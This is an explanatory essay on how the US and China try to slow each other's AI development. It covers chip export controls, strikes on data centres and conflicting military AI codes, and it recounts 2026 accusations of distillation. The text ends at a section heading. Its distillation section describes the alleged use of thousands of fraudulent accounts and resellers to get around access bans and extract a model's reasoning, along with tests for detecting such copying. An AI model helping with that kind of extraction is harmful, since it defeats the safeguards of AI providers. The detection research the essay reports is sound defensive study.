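# How rival states try to slow each other's AI development, and why

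## What an AI race between states is, and what it means to stall a rival

An AI race between states is a competition in which governments try to have more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, because they expect a lead to bring wealth and military power. The most important race today is between the United States and China. A government can help its own developers go faster. It can also try to slow its rival, for instance by banning the sale of computer chips to it or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. *Stalling* is any act by a state meant to slow, degrade or stop a rival's AI development.

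At the end of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months.

Scholars use the word "race" loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no shared definition of it, and its editors mention another article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. It is not certain that both countries are racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States, where a congressional commission asked in 2024 for a programme on the scale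 of the Manhattan Project, but they do not think China is yet determined to race to the most powerful forms of AI. A government that believes it is in a race will act on that belief, so this uncertainty matters less for stalling than one might expect.

### What a frontier model takes to build

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer first trains a very large network on text, mostly from the internet, until the network predicts that text well (pre-training). The developer then trains it further on chosen tasks, worked examples and feedback (post-training). Training the model and serving it to millions of users both require *compute*, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Besides chips, a developer needs electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. A rival can interfere with all of these, some much more easily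 than others.

Chips are the easiest target because so few companies can make them. According to a podcast episode on Chinese AI from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory, which China cannot yet make enough of. A company that cannot buy the chips can still rent time on them abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. A government that wants to slow a rival therefore has to consider the countries that host data centres as well as those that make chips.

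Electricity is harder for a rival to restrict. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and no foreign supplier can cut it off, so an outsider who wanted to slow Chinese AI through the power supply would have to use a cyberattack or bombing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that the surplus helps China much, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity and spare power cannot replace missing chips.

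No one can easily deny a rival the raw text of the web, since Chinese and American developers pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Data for post-training is easier to restrict. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data, which companies sell and a government can forbid them to sell. The answers of a stronger model also make good training data, but the model's owner can try to cut off anyone who harvests them.

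A state can try to attract its rival's researchers or keep its own from leaving. This gives China some leverage over the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, Qian reports, 87 were still there in 2025, and such researchers made up more than a third of the top American talent that year. Algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of a given amount of compute, are the hardest input to withhold because they spread through papers, job changes, theft and talk at parties.

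### Who holds the inputs

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules on which American technology can be exported, and many members of Congress want those rules to be stricter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI develop the leading American models. Nvidia designs the chips that nearly everyone wants, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power. Chinese developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Huawei is China's leading chip designer.

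Companies and their governments often want different things. Nvidia has pressed to sell more chips to China. In January 2026, Washington approved the sale of one of Nvidia's top chips there, but Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it because it wanted to protect its own chip industry. A chip shortage in China can therefore result from Beijing's policies as well as Washington's.

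Several other states hold parts of the supply chain that one of the rivals needs. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The Netherlands is home to the chipmaking equipment company ASML, Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory. Malaysia and Singapore host most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates, have courted American companies with land, money and cheap energy for data centres. China itself dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets and other parts for robots. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) puts China's share of several critical layers of that hardware at roughly 80%.

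### The lead, and two ways to lengthen it

The *lead* is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. Analysts estimate it by looking up when the leader's models first matched the scores of the follower's best models on a range of tests.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both sides are moving at their normal pace. If the leader works 50% faster for a year, it gains six months and the lead grows to thirteen. If it instead halves the follower's pace for a year, the lead also grows to thirteen. But speeding up brings the most powerful AI nearer for everyone, while stalling leaves the leader's own timetable unchanged. This is why stalling appeals even to some people who want AI to develop more slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for the industry to pace itself and, in the same essay, for democracies to keep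 their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Others want to do both, including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The follower's pace depends partly on the leader's, which the calculation above does not account for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. They can use methods that American companies have already proven, buy datasets later at a lower price, and train on the outputs of American models. When the leader speeds up, the follower also speeds up somewhat, so the lead grows by less than the calculation suggests.

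### Why a few months could matter so much

In most industries a lead of half a year would not trouble a foreign ministry. The fear concerns what AI may become. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, perhaps as far ahead of people, Rendall and colleagues suggest, as people are of frogs. Nobody has built it. (American officials now also use the phrase for AI in general. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) shows, an export rule of November 2026 covers "US Super Intelligence semiconductors", which are chips that already exist.)

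AI systems already help to write the software for their successors. If that help became strong enough, each generation might arrive faster than the one before, and a small lead could become a large one. At ten times today's pace, seven months would bring progress that now takes almost six years. The leading state might then gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lasting superiority large enough to impose its will on all other states. Some writers imagine AI that finds every missile submarine, or a perfect missile defence, either of which would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

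There are good reasons to doubt this. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could test such a first strike in real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering a bomb. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government may therefore want to slow a rival without proof that decisive advantage is possible, if it thinks the chance is too large to ignore.

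That fear feeds a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe, the rival responds, and both may end up worse off. Washington may withhold chips to guard against a Chinese military advantage. Beijing may see this as a plan to keep China weak for good, and if it responds in kind, that looks hostile to Washington. AI makes the problem worse because states can't count it the way they count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far the other has got.

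### What counts as stalling, and what does not

Whether a step counts as stalling depends on the government's purpose, which is hard to see. One way to judge the purpose is to ask whether the government would still take the step if it had no effect on the rival's AI.

Ordinary competition is clearly not stalling by this test. A company that hires a Chinese researcher because it wants her work, or wins customers with a better model, harms its competitors only as a by-product. A state scheme to hire researchers mainly to keep them from a rival would be stalling, even though the job offers might look identical.

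A developer that protects its unpublished work from theft is not stalling a rival either. The distinction is less clear for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities at lower cost. A company that blocks such copying is protecting its product. But Qian heard people in Washington ask for stricter measures against distillation so that the United States would be further ahead, and a government that acts for that reason is stalling.

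Stalling a rival is different from voluntary restraint, in which a state slows its own AI development, and from arms control, in which both states agree to limits. Both of these can still change one state's lead over the other.

The definition is harder to apply in three cases. In the first, a government bans chip sales to a rival because the police there use AI to track a minority. If the ban covers only the police and their suppliers, concern for human rights is enough to explain it. If it covers every buyer in the country, including firms that make tools for accountants, the government probably also wants to slow the rival. A rule's breadth is better evidence of its purpose than the reasons given in its preamble. But a ban sincerely meant to protect human rights can still count as stalling, because the definition doesn't require bad faith or a single motive.

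When a state bans a rival's app at home, the developer loses customers but keeps its chips, staff and data. The existing American limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, are similar. Such measures usually aim to protect domestic users or industry, and in that case they are not stalling. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so losing a market may still shrink their research budgets. If the banning state also pressed third countries to shut the app out, the case for calling it stalling would be much stronger, since protecting its own users would no longer explain the policy.

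A safety treaty may also happen to favour the leader, for example by freezing both sides' models at their present level. A follower that fears accidents may sign it willingly, which makes it arms control on unequal terms. But if the leader gets the signature by threatening to cut off chips, the threat counts as stalling. Followers have reason to be wary of such treaties. Beijing called Amodei's essay "fearmongering" and accused American developers of "malicious competition". Its suspicion had some basis, because the essay also repeated his call for tighter export controls.

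### The means, from licences to bombs

The mildest way to stall a rival is legal denial, in which a state forbids its own companies, or foreign ones that use its technology, from supplying it. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes the ban as an attempt "to maintain an edge" in the rivalry. A November 2026 rule extends the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad.

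Economic retaliation applies more pressure. A state withholds other goods, or access to its market, to punish the rival or win a concession. China used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute, and its limits on magnet exports have affected Tesla's humanoid robot, The Straits Times reports. How far this counts as stalling is debatable, because China mainly wanted a better trade deal, and AI hardware was only one of the things it harmed.

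Covert disruption includes cyberattacks on a developer, sabotage of its equipment and the assassination of its researchers. No cases between the United States and China are publicly known so far, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a victim may not recognise sabotage or may prefer not to admit it. One theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on the threat of such disruption.

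AI facilities have been attacked in war, though not in the contest between the two leading powers. In April 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays Iranian reports that the strike hit the data centre behind the country's AI platform. Satellite images in Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) confirm damage to a campus building. The purpose of the strike is much less clear. The university's president believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI, while the United States and Israel say their campaign aimed at capabilities connected with the war.

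Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones the day after the war began. More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. These were ordinary cloud facilities that ran banking apps and company software. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened American technology firms, accusing them of contributing to the attacks on Iran. Retaliation explains the strikes at least as well as a wish to slow American AI does.

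The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over the other's seemingly harmless research. They are less sure that peace would hold if one side could see that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

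## Conflicting codes of conduct and how they become a reason to hold a rival back

A government can want to slow a rival's AI because it objects to what the rival would do with it, even if it doesn't fear a decisive strategic advantage. The United States and China each have a *code of conduct* for AI, meaning the rules, binding or voluntary, for how it may be built and used. Both codes leave much about weapons to the judgment of the government that wrote them.

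### The American code

The main American text on weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve each shot, though many people read it that way. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and kinds of war. The human judgment may come well before the shot, when a commander decides where, when and why to use the weapon.

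Most of the directive concerns procedure. Developers must test a weapon against realistic countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a ship. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive it for urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

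In November 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a voluntary list of good practices. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not.

American policy has since moved towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and cites adversaries' progress in AI as one reason American forces may need complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the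 Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon also wants its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

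The American broadcaster VOA quotes Donald Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

### The Chinese code

China has published nothing for its armed forces as detailed as the American directive, so outsiders must infer its military code from diplomatic papers. In a position paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China asked states, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage.

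At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed in 2022 to divide these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal;
- no human can intervene or control it at any point in its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself, so that it ends up doing things humans did not expect.

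It is hard to imagine a general wanting a weapon with all five features. On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, so a drone that hunts on its own for an hour but obeys a recall signal is acceptable. China had also said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, covers civilian AI as well. It claims that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. By that standard, American export controls are themselves a breach of good conduct.

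Inside China, the rules are stricter and legally binding. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. China also requires labels on AI-generated content. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, lists the labelling measures among the world's few binding AI rules, while all her American entries are voluntary commitments, frameworks or guidelines.

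### What the two governments have agreed to

Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on a code for all countries at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both joined a vague call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, neither country signed the joint declaration. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

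The 20 principles agreed in A Coruña were more concrete than the earlier texts, though no more binding. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command and, where security allowed, sharing information about national oversight. Directive 3000.09 already covers much of this, so Washington's refusal probably had little to do with the substance. Several delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave the more general explanation that governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones to accept them.

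The two leaders got a little further on their own in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both reported this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached a broader and much looser understanding. The public knows about it mainly from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". (SI, short for super intelligence, here means AI.) The first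 statement covers every military decision, even routine ones, while the second covers only major actions. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no text to settle which version applies or what "major" means.

Trump and Xi could have put in writing their agreement to keep humans in charge of AI military decisions. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump confirmed that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but at the same press conference he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

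### Three kinds of conflict

Sometimes a rule burdens one side but not its rival. An American company that builds an autonomous weapon must get senior officials to approve it twice. The Chinese army may have similar checks, but it has not published them, and Americans who assume it has none will conclude that Chinese weapons reach the field faster. Chinese companies can make the opposite complaint. They must screen and label what their models produce, while the US government, in the view of the London think tank Chatham House, prefers to shield its industry from any regulation.

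Rivals can also both adopt rules for AI but forbid different things. The American memorandum of June 2026 prohibits the country's security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias, while Chinese law requires AI companies to suppress certain political speech. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square complies with Chinese law, but it would break the American rule if a US intelligence agency built it. This difference causes friction mainly when models are exported, as both countries' models are. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia that adopts one also takes on some of the political choices of the people who trained it. Csernatoni describes a wider competition in which states and companies try to make their own standards universal.

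Finally, both sides may use the same words when neither can check what the other does, as with the Shenzhen understanding. Suppose a Chinese air-defence system proposes a target and an officer has three seconds to press a button. Beijing could truthfully say that a human was involved. Washington could say the same of a commander who released a swarm of drones an hour earlier, because the American directive counts that decision as human judgment. From outside, a missile fired by a person looks the same as one fired by software. Each government can therefore suspect the other of cheating even if both are keeping their word as they understand it.

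### From conflicting codes to stalling

A government that dislikes its rival's conduct could protest, improve its defences or change its own rules. To conclude that it should slow the rival down, it needs an argument with four premises:

1. The rival will use AI in ways that our code forbids.
2. This will harm us or put us at a disadvantage.
3. No agreement can bind the rival.
4. Slowing the rival's AI costs less than tolerating what it would do.

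Officials seldom spell out all four, but most of them appear somewhere in American policy.

**Will the rival do what our code forbids?** The June memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It gives no examples. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. That aim is consistent with the charge but doesn't prove it, and in its new doctrine the Pentagon also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations".

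This premise is weak on autonomous weapons because the American code forbids so little. The American directive allows weapons that pick their own targets, so a Chinese weapon that did the same would not violate it. The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reason not to let software start a war, because it guards its control over the army closely. Practice may matter more than the written rules, since an army that doesn't test its autonomous weapons properly will field worse ones sooner. But outsiders know very little about how China tests its weapons, so they can't show that it tests them less thoroughly. The premise is much better supported on censorship, where China's published laws require what the American memorandum prohibits.

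Chinese censorship threatens American security less clearly than autonomous weapons do, because it mostly harms people in China. Americans may reasonably care about those people, but that is a separate argument from their own security. With weapons, the harm to outsiders is easier to see. An army whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones don't, particularly when jamming has cut the link to the operator. American officials have said that they may be "compelled" to develop fully autonomous weapons if competitors do. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and blames them for cyberattacks, a more immediate harm.

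However, reckless weapons may hurt their owner most. Anthropic has insisted that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic is right, an army that rushes them into service risks shooting down its own aircraft. But an accident might also do damage across the border. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", though he concedes that nobody has yet worked out concretely how such an error would start a war.

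A state that does face a disadvantage because of its own code can loosen the code instead of stalling its rival. Washington seems to be doing this already. The further it goes, the less its code handicaps it, and the weaker the code becomes as a reason to hold China back. Supporters of stalling can reply that slowing China would allow the United States to keep its code. I find no sign that Washington has held China back for that purpose.

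Chatham House thinks enforceable AI agreements between the United States and China are politically untenable at present. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. If so, any promise about AI would rest on trust, and there is little between the two countries.

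But Washington is partly responsible for the obstacle. It declined to sign 20 non-binding principles in February, which weakens any complaint it makes that nobody will agree to rules. The obstacle may also be temporary. Chatham House itself expects that a crisis could make governments cooperate, and in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Some methods of verification, such as counting chips, would not require access to model weights.

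An agreement about how AI is used, though, is much harder to check than one about how much computing power goes into it. Counting chips can't show whether an officer looked at a target before approving it. This premise is therefore stronger for military conduct than for AI development in general.

The weakest step in the argument seems to be the claim that slowing the rival has fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Export controls restrict AI in general, but the conduct that the codes forbid often needs very little of it. The software that lets a small drone recognise a tank can run on a cheap chip inside the drone, and Chinese censorship worked before the latest models existed. A ban on the best chips may delay a hospital's diagnostic system by a year without delaying the drone. It also gives the rival a reason to retaliate and to make its own chips. China is already trying to make them,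 although Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind".

The best reply is that drones are only part of the worry. Systems that sift intelligence, plan campaigns or find weaknesses in software do benefit from frontier models, and a supplier cannot sell a chip that hospitals can use but the military cannot. If these are the uses that matter, a broad control may be the only kind that affects them. How much it would slow them is an empirical question that can't be settled by objecting to a rival's conduct.

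The events of November 2026 suggest that the codes have only limited influence on American policy. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips and rented computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI, and the day after that Bessent said that the restrictions would stay and that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that Bessent's department had helped to write the rule. If China's military conduct were the main reason for the controls, one would expect a promise of better conduct to lead to at least some discussion of relaxing them. A defender of the controls could answer that a promise nobody can check deserves no reward. But Bessent's stated reason was that the United States "must stay ahead", which would still apply even if China adopted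 the American code word for word.

### The same argument from Beijing

A Chinese official could use the same four premises, and for some of them he would have better documentary evidence. China's code says the major powers should not seek absolute military advantage, while the American memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". In September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). China's code also opposes exclusive blocs. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding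 sensitive AI technology*).

On weapons, however, Beijing has the same problem as Washington. China's proposal treats a weapon as unacceptable only if nobody can stop it, and Directive 3000.09 commits the Pentagon to systems that people can disengage or deactivate. American autonomous weapons are therefore acceptable under the proposal. Beijing can reply, as Washington does, that practice may differ from the text, and it can cite an American doctrine that openly considers complete autonomy.

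The harm to China would be partly military, since a faster American force could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. It would also be political, because the Communist Party sees an American chatbot that speaks freely about the party as a threat to its rule. There is a good moral objection that the party has no right to protection from criticism, but it will not persuade a government whose code is based on the opposite view. China can also block foreign chatbots at home, which prevents most of the political harm without slowing anyone's AI.

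China has good reason to doubt that an agreement would last. The memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that Biden had issued less than two years earlier, and it also ordered changes to the weapons directive. An unwritten understanding with one president may not last beyond his term. Washington would answer, correctly, that China refused to sign in Seoul when the United States was willing to, and that China will not let inspectors in. Each government can therefore cite the other's refusals as proof that agreement is impossible.

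The trade-offs are different for China. It can damage the American AI industry by withholding minerals or magnets, but if it slowed the leader, its own developers would lose some of the help they get from following close behind. It would also invite tighter chip controls while it still needs foreign chips. Slowing the leader is therefore worthwhile for a follower only if it objects very strongly to the leader's conduct or expects the leader to cut it off anyway.

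## Disputes over the results: copied models, disputed leads and contested uses

The United States and China also quarrel over AI models that already exist. The US government accuses Chinese developers of copying American models. The two governments disagree about how good their best models are, and each suspects that the other country's models are dangerous. They also have not agreed on who would benefit if one country got far ahead. A government can cite any of these disputes as a reason to slow its rival, though some would be much easier to settle than others.

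### How distillation works

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and usually a weaker one, the student. The student's developer typically takes four steps:

1. It collects or writes many questions, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out the poor answers, often by having another model score them.
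4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left.

The student then tends to handle similar problems as the teacher would, although nobody has taken the teacher's weights. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train an Alibaba model.

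A teacher model can also set tasks for the student model or score its attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts it to score higher next time. A developer without a good way to score the attempts can use the teacher instead.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need chips. The practice is legal and common, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and the dispute is about developers who allegedly used the answers this way in secret and on a huge scale.

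### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. These totals are a poor guide to what each company gained, since the Shanghai researchers built their whole training set from 5,000 answers. The gain also depends on what each company asked for. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is especially useful for training.

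The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based principally in China. Anthropic then accused Alibaba too, attributing 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to it in a letter reported in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns by several Chinese developers.

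On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the advisory, which lists the American models each company allegedly targeted. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models. They also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

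None of the six answered The Next Web's questions. Moonshot had earlier told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model, released in July, came from changes to the model's architecture. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the charges as lacking "any actual evidence" and accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also points out that Chinese models have appeared very soon after American ones, presumably too soon for copying. This argument is weak because developers can train a new model on the outputs of an older one, and Anthropic claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

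The charge of a double standard is stronger. American developers also trained on other people's work, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as Fortune (2026) points out. But even if Anthropic is being hypocritical, that does not show that the Chinese companies are innocent.

### What outsiders can check

The Reuters review confirms that Chinese researchers and companies train models on the output of American models, a practice they have described openly. But the published examples mostly concern smaller models and don't show that anyone used fake accounts. Outsiders must trust the American companies and agencies on that point. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which it traced to named researchers, but the only prompt it published was an approximation. Just Security, which favours sanctions,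 concedes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

Users noticed in January that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the developer behind AI-written stories and articles. The best models correctly identified the developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Distillation would explain this, but so might training on web pages where people had posted Claude's writing, which would require no fake accounts.

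Researchers also use statistical tests to look for subtler traces. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a possible trace of OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek's R1. It also reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS may show the influence of a family of models that includes R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which would fit Beijing's countercharge. That result is highly uncertain, and the family also includes o1, so the influence may have come from OpenAI's own model.

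Even if all the accusations are true, it is unclear how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag of about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as having four times as many chips. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design matter as well. Better algorithms would also shorten the lag, so its being smaller than expected doesn't show which account is right.

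A White House official also claims that Moonshot used illegally obtained Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, accessing them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed this, and Moonshot had not responded when The Straits Times reported it. At the time, American rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, so the accusation depends on how these chips got to Thailand. A person who knows Moonshot's operations says it prefers foreign data centres, but that doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chips. Shipping records and serial numbers might show whether they were smuggled, which makes this accusation easier to check than one about training data.

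### What would settle the question of copying

The two governments would need a shared definition of improper distillation and an agreed way to gather evidence. Their positions on the definition could be reconciled. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

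A definition of theft could include using false identities and extracting reasoning that a developer had tried to hide. Countries would find it harder to agree on whether to include evading regional bans. Anthropic refuses all commercial customers in China, so a Chinese company can hardly use Claude without breaking Anthropic's rules, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a definition that depends on an American company's sales policy.

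*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) shows what an agreed test for distillation might look like. Chen and Du trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. A suspect model that predicts it as well as the first group has probably learned from the teacher. The test identified every distilled model at a threshold that would wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty.

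The suspect models tested had about 3 billion parameters, or weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Training comparison models of that size would be extremely expensive. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so an auditor could examine the model without Moonshot's help. But Anthropic would have to give the auditor samples of Claude's reasoning, which it wants to protect.

### From accusation to sanctions

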